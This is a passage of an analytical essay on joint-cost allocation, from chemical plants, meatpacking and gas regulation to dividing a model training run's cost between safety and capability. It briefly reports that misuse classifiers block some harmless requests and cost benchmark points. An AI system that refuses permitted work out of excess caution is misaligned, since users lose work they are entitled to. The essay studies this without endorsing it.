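The physical units method is easy to apply, and its charges do not change with prices, but it does not reflect what the products are worth. If the plant sold X unrefined and its price fell from $10 to $8 a litre, X would appear to lose $80,000, because the method would still charge it $10 a litre. But if the plant poured the X away, it would lose $320,000 of sales and save none of the joint cost.

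In *Cost Allocation II*, an accounting lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Roychowdhury (2004) shows where this mistake can lead. A chicken costs $2.00 to buy and cut up. After the cost of preparing each part for sale, the fillets bring in $1.60, the drumsticks $0.76 and the wings $0.14, so the firm makes $0.50 on each bird. If it divides the $2.00 by weight, the wings are charged $0.25 and appear to lose $0.11. If the firm drops the wings, the $2.00 is split between the fillets and drumsticks, and the drumsticks appear to lose $0.10. If it then drops the drumsticks because of that apparent loss, it actually loses $0.40 a bird, since the fillets alone don't cover the $2.00.

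Roychowdhury concludes that firms should divide joint costs only by net realizable value, which shows a profit on all three parts of the chicken. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because any division that charges each part less than it brings in would also keep the firm from dropping any of them. One such division charges $1.50 to the fillets, $0.45 to the drumsticks and $0.05 to the wings, and there are many others.

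When the products have prices at the split-off point, textbooks tend to prefer the relative sales value method. Derichs gives as reasons that the method is simple, puts all the products on a common basis, best measures the benefits each receives, and does not depend on what the firm does with them later. It also gives every product the same margin at that point (50 percent for both X and Y), so no product can appear to lose money while the process as a whole makes a profit.

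The formula produces the equal margins, however, so a manager can learn nothing about X or Y from them. The charges also depend on market prices. If the split-off price of Y fell from $40 to $20, the charge to X would rise from $200,000 to $300,000, even though the plant used the same materials and made the same number of litres. A manager who judged the plant's efficiency by the cost of X would mistake the fall in Y's price for a loss of efficiency.

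The net realizable value method is useful when products have no split-off prices because nobody buys them unrefined. Its weakness is that it treats refining as adding no more value than it costs, and so credits all the profit to the joint process. In the example, the method values X at $25 a litre at the split-off point and Y at $50, although buyers there pay only $10 for X and $40 for Y. X's share of the joint cost rises from a third to a half because refining X is so profitable, even though that profit doesn't come from the joint process.

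The distortion can be large. Martin, in *The Traditional Two Stage Cost Allocation Approach*, describes an invented company that raises chickens and sells them fried in its own restaurants. The raw meat would fetch $160,000, but its net realizable value is $350,000. Most of the $600,000 in final sales comes from the restaurants' work, yet the net realizable value method credits the profit on that work to the farm. Martin still considers it the next best method when the raw meat has no market.

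The constant-gross-margin variant spreads profit over all the costs, including refining. According to Martin, its advocates argue that a firm has no use for separate margins on joint products, because it can't stop making one and keep making the other. Critics reply that the products are not all equally profitable, so an accountant should not show them as equal. The variant can also produce a negative charge. In Martin's example, the joint cost is $110,000 and the overall margin is 40 percent. Fried dark meat sells for $200,000, so its costs must total $120,000, but cooking and serving it already cost $150,000. The accountant must therefore charge dark meat negative $30,000 of the joint cost and white meat $140,000, which is more than the entire joint cost.

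### Why these costs cannot justify prices

Using a value-based method to defend a price is circular. Suppose a customer complains that unrefined Y, at $40 a litre, is too expensive compared with X at $10. The manufacturer replies that, by the relative sales value method, Y costs $20 and X costs $5, so it charges twice the cost of each. But the method assigns Y four times the cost of X only because Y sells for four times the price.

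If the plant raised the price of Y to $60 and still sold all of it, Y's cost would rise to $22.50 and X's would fall to $3.75, and the two products would again have equal markups. The customer could therefore never use these costs to show that one price was too high compared with the other. The Committee on Price Determination ruled the method out for decisions about prices or relative outputs for this reason.

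Jensen (1973), in *The Role of Cost in Pricing Joint Products*, put the objection in mathematical form for products that a firm makes in fixed proportions. In the chemical plant, each litre of Y comes with two litres of X, at a joint cost of $30. Any full division of that cost has to satisfy one equation:

2 × (charge per litre of X) + (charge per litre of Y) = $30

Many pairs of charges satisfy this condition, such as $5 and $20 or $10 and $10. Jensen showed that if the plant's managers knew how much customers would buy at every price, they could calculate the most profitable prices, and those prices would determine a single pair of charges. But when the plant refines everything, the managers have to find the prices before the charges, so the charges cannot help them set the prices.

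Jensen found an exception. Suppose the plant sells some of its X unrefined at $10 a litre, in a market so competitive that its own sales do not affect the price. Refining another litre of X then means giving up $10, so the charge for X is $10. The equation leaves $10 for Y. Refining adds $30 a litre, so the marginal cost of refined Y is $40. The plant can calculate this without knowing the best price for refined Y. It can then experiment with that price, making more Y as long as each extra litre adds more than $40 to revenue. The exception requires an outside market that sets the value of one product, fixed proportions, and a plant that can easily change how much it produces.

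This circularity is a practical problem when governments regulate prices by cost. In the 1960s, the US Federal Power Commission set maximum prices for natural gas from the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, where companies often found oil and gas together. In *The Permian Basin Area Rate Cases and the Regulatory Determination of Price*, Kitch (1967) argued that there was no economically rational way to divide the costs among oil, gas and condensates, the light liquids that come up with them. The commission's staff estimated that gas cost 9.09 cents per thousand cubic feet, while the commission arrived at 16.43 cents for new gas and 14.39 cents for old.

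Part of the difference arose because the commission allowed producers a 12 percent return on their investment, while its staff had used 9.5 percent. Kitch also criticized the commission for leaving out gas that came up with oil, though this gas made up two-thirds of the basin's production. One reason the commission gave was that the cost of this gas depended heavily on how one divided costs between gas and oil. According to a summary of the later Supreme Court case on Justia, a legal website, the commission did find that such gas cost less than gas from gas wells. So it could compare the two costs even though it had no reliable figure for one of them. Kitch thought leaving out the cheaper gas had raised the result considerably.

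### Why manufacturers must choose anyway

A company that sold everything it made by the end of each year could report its profit without dividing the joint cost. Most companies, like the packer with its hides, have unsold stock to value, and the cost they assign to that stock reduces profit only when they sell it. Suppose the chemical plant ends its first year having sold everything except 10,000 litres of refined X. Each litre's cost is $5 for refining plus its share of the joint cost.

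| Method | Joint cost per litre of X | Value of unsold X | Profit for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical units | $10.00 | $150,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Relative sales value | $5.00 | $100,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Net realizable value | $7.50 | $125,000 | $1,225,000 |
| Constant gross margin | $10.00 | $150,000 | $1,250,000 |

The plant can therefore report up to $50,000 more profit this year by choosing one method over another. The choice changes how much profit it reports in each year but not the total. If the last 10,000 litres sell for $30 each the next year, the whole batch makes a profit of $1.4 million under every method.

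Companies that follow international accounting rules value such stock under the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories* (IAS 2). IAS 2 requires a company to value its stock at the lower of cost and net realizable value, and to count production costs as part of cost. When a company cannot separately identify what each joint product cost to make, paragraph 14 requires it to divide the cost "on a rational and consistent basis." The paragraph offers relative sales value as an example, measured either when the products become separately identifiable or when production is complete.

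IAS 2 gives relative sales value only as an example, so it allows other methods. Because the method must be consistent, the plant cannot divide by litres one year and by prices the next to improve its reported profit. The company must also disclose its accounting policies for measuring stock, so readers can allow for them when comparing the plant with another company. But paragraph 14 does not define "rational," and an accountant could give a sensible reason for at least three of the four figures in the table, so the standard falls well short of providing the conclusive reason that Thomas wanted.

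American tax rules give companies less freedom. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inventories of miners and manufacturers*, a company that makes several kinds, sizes or grades of product in one process may value its stock by allocated cost if the tax authority consents and the company follows a recognized trade practice. The allocation must also bear "a reasonable relation" to the products' selling prices. Splitting the cost by litres would meet this condition only if the products had fairly similar prices per litre, and X and Y do not.

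A company could avoid the choice by valuing its stock at what it expects to receive for it, much as Thomas suggested for the packer's hides. IAS 2 allows this for producers of farm goods, forest products and minerals where it is well-established practice in their industry. The practice can arise when a forward contract or government guarantee assures the sale, or when an active market leaves almost no risk of failing to sell. Martin notes the usual objection that the company reports income before it has made the sale. If the chemical plant valued its 10,000 litres at $30 each, it would report the full $1.4 million in the first year, including $300,000 that no customer had yet paid or promised to pay. The risk of never receiving that income is small for wheat under contract but much greater for a chemical that may not find a buyer.

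Manufacturers most often divide a joint cost to value their stock, but Derichs also mentions price regulation, insurance and legal settlements, and contracts that reimburse the cost of only some of a company's products. If a fire destroyed 5,000 litres of unrefined Y and the insurer had agreed to pay its cost, the plant would receive $50,000 under the physical units method and $100,000 under the relative sales value method.

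### By-products

Accountants usually don't give by-products a share of the joint cost. IAS 2 describes a common treatment, in which the company values the by-product at net realizable value and subtracts that amount from the cost of the main product. Suppose the chemical process also leaves 5,000 litres of sludge that sells for $2 a litre and costs $2,000 to haul. The sludge brings in $8,000 net, so the plant divides $592,000 instead of $600,000 between X and Y. Even a large percentage error in valuing the sludge would barely change the amount divided.

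Derichs distinguishes two ways of timing the entry. Under the production method, the plant records the $8,000 as stock and reduces the cost of the main products as soon as the sludge appears. Under the sales method, it records nothing until it sells the sludge. Companies often use the sales method because it is simpler and the amounts are small. However, a manager could save up sludge and sell it in a weak year to raise that year's profit. Derichs prefers the production method, which matches the by-product's value to the period in which the plant made it.

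Treating a product as a by-product can give the main product a negative cost if the by-product is valuable enough. If the plant called Y a by-product of X, it would subtract Y's $1 million net realizable value from the $600,000 joint cost, and X would cost minus $400,000. The Committee on Price Determination called such results absurd. It also complained that the main product's cost would change whenever the by-product's price did, which would hide any change in the plant's efficiency.

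Some oil refiners used a modified version to reduce this problem. They treated gasoline as the main product. They could convert kerosene and distillate fuel oil into gasoline, so they valued each by how much gasoline it would yield compared with raw crude, rather than at its market price. They subtracted only the heavy residual oil, which would yield no more gasoline, at its actual selling price. A change in the price of kerosene then did not change the cost of gasoline, and the refiner could see whether it was more profitable to convert the kerosene or sell it. The committee thought that, of the accounting methods in general use, this one came closest to the correct economic answer for products made in variable proportions. The method depends on the refiner's ability to turn one product into another.

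### What all the methods need

All these methods assume that the process yields at least two outputs. That is easy to take for granted in a chemical plant, but not in a training run that yields a single model. With only one output, every formula allocates the full $600,000 to it.

The methods also require a split-off point, where the accountant counts the litres of each product and finds their prices, if they have any. The accountant assigns later costs to one product or the other. If X and Y never separated, the accountant could not tell which of them the $200,000 of refining was for, and the net realizable value method would have no separable costs to subtract.

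Finally, the outputs need either a common physical measure or separate prices. Litres work for X and Y because both are liquids. For a well that yields barrels of oil and cubic feet of gas, the accountant has to choose a common measure, such as energy content, and the choice affects the result. Prices need no conversion because they are already in dollars, but each product must have its own price, or one the accountant can estimate from what buyers would pay for it alone. If the plant sold X and Y only as a mixture at $20 a litre, it would know that the batch was worth $1.2 million but not how much of that customers were paying for Y.

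## Applying the three methods to a single model

A chemist could measure how much X and how much Y a litre of the mixture contains, but the $100 million training run produces a single file of weights, and nobody can separate the safe part from the rest. An accountant who applies the three standard methods to this run cannot get past a different step in each.

### Weights, test scores and tokens

The physical units method needs a quantity of each output, measured in a shared unit. Weights are the most obvious thing to count in a model, but the model uses the same weights to write a program and to decline to help with a poison, so the accountant has no number of "safety weights" to put into the formula. Even if an engineer found a million weights that mattered especially for refusals, changing them could still affect other answers, and counting them would show where the behavior sits in the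 model rather than what it cost to put there.

Test scores are no better as a basis for dividing the cost. Suppose the model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and solves 60 of 100 programming problems. The two scores add up to 155, and safety accounts for 61 percent of that, so the formula assigns it $61 million. If the developer switches to harder programming problems and the model solves only 30, safety's share rises to $76 million, even though the model hasn't changed.

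Tokens look more promising. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and developers count their training data in tokens. Suppose the run uses 10 trillion tokens and the developer has labelled 200 billion of them as safety data, such as examples of refusing a dangerous request. That is 2 percent, so the formula charges safety $2 million. (The misuse classifier also costs $2 million, but this is a coincidence.)

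The method meets two of Thomas's three conditions, because the two charges add up to $100 million and the developer can specify the method in advance. If every token takes the same amount of compute, $2 million is also about what the developer would save by leaving out the safety data. But the figure measures the make-up of the data, which can change while the model stays the same.

Suppose another 300 billion tokens are examples of the model checking with its user before deleting files. This habit makes the model a better assistant and a less dangerous one. If the developer relabels these examples as safety data, the cost charged to safety rises from $2 million to $5 million, even though the run and the model are the same.

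The model can also become safer while the charge stays the same. If the developer removes 100 billion tokens of text about making weapons, the cost of the run falls to about $99 million, but safety's charge remains $2 million because the deleted text can't be counted. If the safety examples are poorly chosen, the developer could double their number and report a charge of $4 million without making the model any safer.

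Tokens also differ in how much compute they take. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own attempts before the developer can train on them. If each safety token took five times as much compute as the others, weighting tokens by compute would raise safety's charge to $9.3 million. This corrects the arithmetic, but it amounts to allocating the cost by logged chip-hours, which leaves out the pretraining that the safety examples depend on.

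Outsiders usually can't do even this calculation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how the company trained and tested them, names several kinds of training data, including public web pages and text generated by other models, but gives no quantities. It describes the later training as aiming to make an assistant that behaves according to the values in a document called Claude's constitution. That aim is too broad to give an obvious line between safety data and everything else, so two employees with full access to the data might well label it differently.

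### One price for two properties

The relative sales value method requires the price each output would sell for at the split-off point. Developers commonly charge for the use of a model by the token. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Harmlessness has no separate price. If the $100 million run yields one product with one price, that product accounts for all the sales, so the method assigns it the full $100 million.

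An accountant could try to fill in the missing values by asking what the developer would lose without each property. Suppose the model earns $400 million. Without its safety properties it would earn only $100 million, because many companies would refuse to let their customers use it. Without its capability it would earn nothing, because nobody would pay for a model that cannot do anything. By this method, safety contributes $300 million and capability $400 million, for a total of $700 million, which is $300 million more than the model earns.

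The excess arises because each property raises the value of the other. Capability alone would earn $100 million and safety alone nothing, so $300 million of the revenue depends on the model having both. Removing either property loses that $300 million, so the accountant has counted it twice. The bakery's oven and van interacted in the same way, but their interaction was worth $78 out of $450 in the first year, compared with three-quarters of the revenue here.

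To divide the $100 million, the accountant has to bring the $700 million back down to $400 million. The table gives three ways to do this.

| How the accountant credits the revenue | Safety | Capability | Safety's share of the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale both contributions down in proportion | $171 million | $229 million | $43 million |
| Credit capability with what it earns alone, and safety with the rest | $300 million | $100 million | $75 million |
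| Credit safety with what it earns alone, and capability with the rest | $0 | $400 million | $0 |

All three use the same revenue figures, so learning those figures more precisely would not help the accountant to choose among them.

The figures would be hard to learn in any case, since nobody sells the same model with and without its safety properties to the same customers. Anthropic came fairly close in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a wider release. In June, with new safeguards, it offered Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. This sequence suggests that safety can greatly increase a capable model's revenue. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so comparing sales before and after would mix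 the effect of the safeguards with the effect of the price.

Safety measures can also reduce sales. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that stretch over many requests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post about the company's stock market filing, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned Fable's data retention as one of several reasons why revenue grew by "only" 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The others included some unpopular models and a strong competitor. The $300 million in the example would have to be a net figure, after subtracting the sales lost because the safety measures drove customers away.

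### Subtracting later costs

The net realizable value method handles joint products that have no prices until after further processing, but it can't divide the cost between safety and capability here because the model is the only product. Suppose the developer spends $150 million on the chips that answer customers' requests and $2 million on the classifier that blocks misuse. Subtracting both from the $400 million of sales gives the model a net realizable value of $248 million. Since this is all the value there is to divide, the model again bears the whole $100 million joint cost. The constant-gross-margin variant gives the same result. Total costs are $252 million, so the overall margin is 37 percent, and the model earns that margin when it is charged $100 million.

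The classifier's cost is separable, and similar classifiers are in use. Anthropic says that when the classifiers on Fable 5 detect possible misuse, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. But identifying a separable cost helps divide the joint cost only if safety has a sales value from which to subtract it.

The accountant could subtract the later costs from the invented contributions of $300 million and $400 million, but this requires a second allocation, to divide the $150 million cost of the answering chips between safety and capability. Charging it all to capability leaves safety with $298 million and capability with $250 million, so safety bears $54 million of the run. Charging half to each leaves $223 million and $325 million, so safety bears $41 million. Neither split is better justified, because the same second of computing produces an answer that is both useful and harmless.

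### Outputs and properties

All three methods fail because they require joint products to be separate by the time the accountant deals with them, but safety and capability are properties of a single model.

Toughened glass is a closer comparison than a steer. A glassmaker heats the panes and cools their surfaces quickly, which makes them stronger and makes them crumble into small blunt pieces when they break. If the treatment costs $1,000 for 100 panes, the glassmaker can charge $10 to each pane. If half the panes are twice the size of the others, people can reasonably disagree about whether to charge by the pane or by the square metre. But the glassmaker has no separate quantities of strength and blunt breakage by which to divide the cost between them, because every square metre of the glass has both.

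One way to tell an output from a property is to ask whether the producer could discard it and keep the rest. The packer can bury the hide and still sell the meat. An AI developer that no longer wanted its model to refuse dangerous requests would have to train it further, which would add to the cost and produce a different model.

The formulas work on a single object if its outputs are distinct enough for someone to measure each one. In depreciation, Thomas's main example, a company can divide the cost of one machine over the three years of its life because it can count the years and observe how much cash came in during each. A model's safety and capability are not distinct in this sense, because both arrive in the same answer.

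This makes the training run different from the cases that worried Thomas. In the chemical plant, there were good reasons for several different charges. For the training run, the formulas give no answers until somebody supplies inputs, such as labels on tokens or estimates of what an unsafe model would earn. They then give rival answers, and the problem Thomas described returns as a dispute about the inputs.

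A good reply from economics is that buyers routinely pay for individual features of a product. By comparing many house sales, an economist can estimate how much an extra bedroom adds to the price, although nobody sells a bedroom by itself. With enough models on the market, an economist could in principle estimate how much more customers pay for a somewhat safer model of the same capability.

Such an estimate could help a developer decide whether to do more safety work, but it would not supply the two values that the formula needs. It gives the price of a little more safety at a given level of capability, and when the two properties interact, that price changes with capability. Multiplying it by all the safety the model has, and doing the same for capability, would give two amounts that need not sum to $400 million. The method also assumes that buyers can choose freely among models that differ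 in safety. Many cannot, because the models with the fewest safeguards are often open only to approved customers.

### Runs that branch

Some training runs do have split-off points. A developer can copy the weights partway through and train the copies differently, which produces two models with separate logs and sometimes separate prices.

Developers make versions of a model without safeguards partly for testing. A version that refuses nothing lets testers see what the model could do for someone who got around its refusals. Anthropic reports in its system card that a "helpful-only" version of the model, with no safeguards, exists during training, and that it gives outside evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training. For instance, Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign.

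Suppose the $100 million run includes such a branch. The developer spends $90 million on training that both versions share, then $7 million to finish the version it will release and $3 million to finish the version for testers. The $7 million and the $3 million are separable costs. The $90 million is a little different from the cost of a steer, because a developer who makes the release version can choose not to make the other. But it is just as hard to trace, because each version uses all of the shared training and canceling one would save none of the $90 million.

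With two models, the standard methods can be applied. Counting each version as one model divides the $90 million equally, which brings the total cost to $52 million for the release version and $48 million for the test version. Dividing it by sales value charges nothing to the test version, which the developer doesn't sell, and the totals become $97 million and $3 million. The two methods give conflicting answers of the kind Thomas had in mind.

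None of these figures is the cost of safety. The release version is the safer of the two, but customers also pay for it to write their software, so its $52 million or $97 million covers capability as well. The test version has had no harmlessness training, but the developer made it to find out how dangerous the model is, which is safety work. The branch lets an accountant divide the total cost between the two models, if arbitrarily, but not between safety and capability.

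Finishing the release version cost $4 million more than finishing the test version. If the two had the same training after the split except for the harmlessness training, then that training added $4 million to the total cost, and anyone with the logs can check the figure. This is an incremental cost in J. M. Clark's sense. It excludes whatever the developer did for safety before the split, such as filtering the pretraining text, and it does not show how to divide the $90 million.

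#### Versions for sale

Developers also sell versions of a model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which the company says allow it to offer Fable to all users. Organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, that the two differ only in Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

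OpenAI has gone further and trained a separate model. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, as a version of OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Cyber*. Both belong to Daybreak, OpenAI's program for security organizations. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that OpenAI added a second, higher tier to the program in August and gave it a model less likely to refuse higher-risk tasks.

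The table compares the price of each restricted version with that of a general model from the same company, in dollars per million input tokens and per million output tokens. The Anthropic prices match those in Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The GPT-5.6 prices come from OpenAI's published price list. The GPT-6 prices come from TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, a software directory entry, and OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reseller's page.

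| Restricted version | Price | General model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | $12.50 / $75 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 |

These are real prices for separate products, so the relative sales value method can use them. Suppose a $100 million run produced Fable and Mythos, and customers spent $380 million on Fable and $20 million on Mythos. The method would allocate $95 million of the cost to Fable and $5 million to Mythos. Because the prices are equal, allocating by token count would give the same result if both sets of customers had the same ratio of input to output tokens.

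The two methods give different results for the OpenAI pair. If GPT-6 Cyber handled 2 percent of the tokens at twice the price, its share of a $100 million shared training cost would be $2 million by tokens and $3.9 million by sales value.

The price gap between two versions of a model doesn't measure the value of safety, because safeguards affect how many people may buy the model. Anthropic charges the same for Fable and Mythos, so by this measure the safeguards that only Fable has would be worth nothing. OpenAI's would be worth less than nothing, since customers pay two to almost four times as much for its restricted-access models. Comparing prices alone repeats the mistake of the accounting students, who compared the prices of X and Y without the quantities.

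The versions also differ in more than safety. An approved security firm may pay extra because GPT-6 Cyber is better at the firm's work. According to OpenAI figures reported by TrustList, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded on 48.5 percent of a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The gap in the last row of the table is probably wider than usual because OpenAI described its price for GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional.

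Even two versions with identical weights can differ in what a customer can do with them. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers block some harmless requests out of caution. So a customer who chooses Fable over Mythos gets more protection against misuse but slightly less usable capability, and the $95 million charged to Fable is for that combination.

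Training after a branch can also serve both safety and capability. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. The first aim concerns capability and the second concerns safety. If this training cost $5 million, the accountant could charge all of it to GPT-6 Cyber rather than Astra. But an investor who asked how much of the $5 million went to safety would raise the original allocation problem again, for a smaller sum.

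Only a branch at the start of training could isolate a purpose, with one model trained for capability alone and another for both capability and safety. But the developer would then have to pay for two whole runs. Comparing their costs and the models' behavior would be an experiment that showed how much safety added to the cost, but it would not divide the cost of either run.

### Safety as a by-product

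By-products normally bear no joint cost, so a developer might avoid the difficulty by calling safety a by-product of capability. The developer would charge capability the $100 million minus any modest value safety had, just as the chemical plant subtracts the $8,000 it earns from sludge.

The proposal has some appeal, because much of what makes a model safe, such as understanding what its user meant, seems to come with what makes it useful. A developer that would have paid for almost the same run anyway could reasonably say that it spent the money for capability and got part of the safety at no extra cost.

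However, a by-product has to be minor, and the safety properties in the example are not. Without them, the developer would lose $300 million of its $400 million in revenue. If the accountant subtracts that $300 million from the run's $100 million cost, the cost of capability comes out at minus $200 million. This is a worse version of the absurdity that the Committee on Price Determination found in valuable by-products.

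The accountant could instead value safety at the price it would sell for by itself, which is zero, and so classify it as scrap. But a factory can discard scrap without losing sales of its main product, whereas this developer would lose three-quarters of its sales if it discarded safety.

Suppose another model's customers hardly care about safety, and it would earn $390 million without its safety properties and $400 million with them. The $10 million difference is small enough to treat safety as a by-product, and subtracting it from the $100 million joint cost leaves $90 million for capability. This result is still unsatisfactory, because if customers later came to value safety at $50 million, the reported cost of capability would fall to $50 million even though the run had used the same chips for the same number of hours.

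Customers' indifference is also a poor reason to treat safety as minor. Sludge is a by-product because it matters little to anyone, and its low sales value is good evidence of that. A low sales value is weak evidence that safety matters little, because the people who benefit from safety are often not the buyers. If a model refuses to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, most of the benefit goes to people who have never paid to use the model.

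A company that says it builds powerful models to learn how to make them safe could just as well call capability the by-product and charge the whole $100 million to safety. Switching the labels would raise the cost assigned to safety from nothing to $100 million without any change in the run.

Safety work can produce real by-products. Suppose the developer's staff wrote a large set of dangerous requests for use in the run, and another company buys a copy for $200,000. The set is a by-product because it can be sold separately and is worth little compared with the model. Under ordinary by-product accounting, the developer can subtract the $200,000 and report that the model cost $99.8 million, but that is still the cost of one model that is both safe and capable.

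## Can safety and capability be varied separately?

None of the standard formulas can divide the cost of the $100 million run between safety and capability, but the developer may still be able to find the marginal cost of each, which is what a little more of it would cost. Refiners can find the marginal cost of gasoline because they can vary the proportions of their outputs. The same method can work for safety and capability, even if they are properties of a single model, as long as the developer can change one while holding the other constant. An experiment can then measure the marginal cost, and a later experiment can show that the first measurement was wrong, so the figure is not incorrigible in Thomas's sense.

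### What marginal costs leave undivided

Suppose $80 million of the $100 million pays for training that any model would need, $5 million for training specific to safety, and $15 million for training specific to capability. The developer tests the finished model for each property, counting from the score it would have had without the specific training, and gets 50 points for safety and 75 for capability. If every point costs as much as the last, the cost of the run follows a simple formula:

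Cost = $80 million + ($100,000 × safety points) + ($200,000 × capability points)

The marginal costs are therefore $100,000 for a point of safety and $200,000 for a point of capability. The developer can use these figures to make decisions. Ten more points of safety would cost another $1 million, and canceling all the safety-specific training would save $5 million.

Experiments that raise or lower the two scores are much less helpful to an investor who wants to divide the whole $100 million. Fifty safety points at $100,000 each and 75 capability points at $200,000 each come to $20 million, which leaves $80 million. The investor cannot use the experiments to divide this remainder, because the developer spends the same $80 million whichever score changes. Safety's share of the run's cost could therefore be anything from $5 million to $85 million.

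The experiments show only how much each property cost beyond the shared training. An accountant might divide the $80 million for the shared training in proportion to these marginal amounts, 5 to 15, which would bring safety's total to $25 million. This assumes that safety depended on the shared training a third as much as capability did, which the experiments didn't measure.

### When marginal costs add up to the total

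In some processes, marginal costs do account for every dollar. The general condition is constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying all the outputs by some factor multiplies the total cost by the same factor. Under this condition, a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler gives:

Total cost = (marginal cost of A × quantity of A) + (marginal cost of B × quantity of B)

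If a refiner with constant returns makes 1 percent more of everything, its total cost rises by 1 percent. That rise must also equal the marginal cost of A times 1 percent of A's quantity, plus the same for B. Multiplying both sides by 100 gives the formula.

For example, suppose a refiner's cost is $50 × √(G² + H²), where G is barrels of gasoline and H is barrels of heating oil. It makes 30,000 barrels of gasoline and 40,000 of heating oil for $2.5 million. The marginal costs at that point are $30 and $40 a barrel, so gasoline accounts for $900,000 and heating oil for $1.6 million, which add up to the full $2.5 million. This works even though making the two together saves the refiner $1 million, since separate plants would cost $1.5 million and $2 million.

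This is the most serious exception to Thomas's thesis so far, because the shares add up to the total cost and rest on marginal costs that anyone can test. But the method still involves choosing to charge every barrel what the last one cost. If the refiner gave up gasoline altogether, it would save only $500,000, not $900,000. Someone who thinks a product's cost is what the firm would save without it has no reason to accept the larger figure.

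The $100 million run does not meet the condition anyway. Under the formula, doubling both scores would cost $120 million, not $200 million, because the developer pays the $80 million only once. The condition can also fail when each point of capability costs more than the one before. If the last of the 75 points cost $2 million, multiplying that by 75 would give $150 million, more than the developer spent on the entire run.

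A refiner knows what it means to make twice as much gasoline, but "twice as safe" has no agreed meaning, and a model that already refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests can't double that score. A developer can still measure the cost of a small improvement, but can't check for constant returns without first settling what "twice as safe" means.

### How scores move across models

Whether a developer can change safety without changing capability, or the reverse, is an empirical question. Some early evidence came from comparing finished models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests of safety, measured anything other than capability.

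They first built a capabilities score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

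Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, reversing the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher result always meant a safer model. The correlation between the two rankings is 100 percent if they are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. For calibration error, they used accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, instead of the capabilities score.

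| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text adventure games | −49.9% |
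| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability about as closely as scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (81.5 percent). Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary capability gains on such benchmarks as safety progress, a practice they called safetywashing.

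The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of property. The Brier score, another common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, also rewards a model for being right more often. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent, against 20.1 percent for RMS calibration error. A developer who made a model more capable would seem to have improved its calibration if they reported the Brier score, but not if they reported RMS calibration error.

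These models are now old, but the larger problem is that a correlation across models doesn't show what a change within one run would do. Large sheep farms produce more mutton and more wool than small ones, but a farmer who switches to a meat breed on the same land gets more mutton and less wool. Similarly, a developer with more chips can train a model that does better on both ETHICS and mathematics, even if there is a trade-off between them at any given budget.

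Low correlations are just as hard to interpret. Some models could have lost capability in exchange for better calibration while larger models improved at both, and the two patterns could roughly cancel out. To find a marginal cost, a developer has to change one thing in training and compare the results. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses this approach to study the cost of safety training in different languages. It compares each safety-trained model with the same model without that training, so that a model's weakness in, say, Swahili does not count as a cost of safety.

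### Properties that rise together

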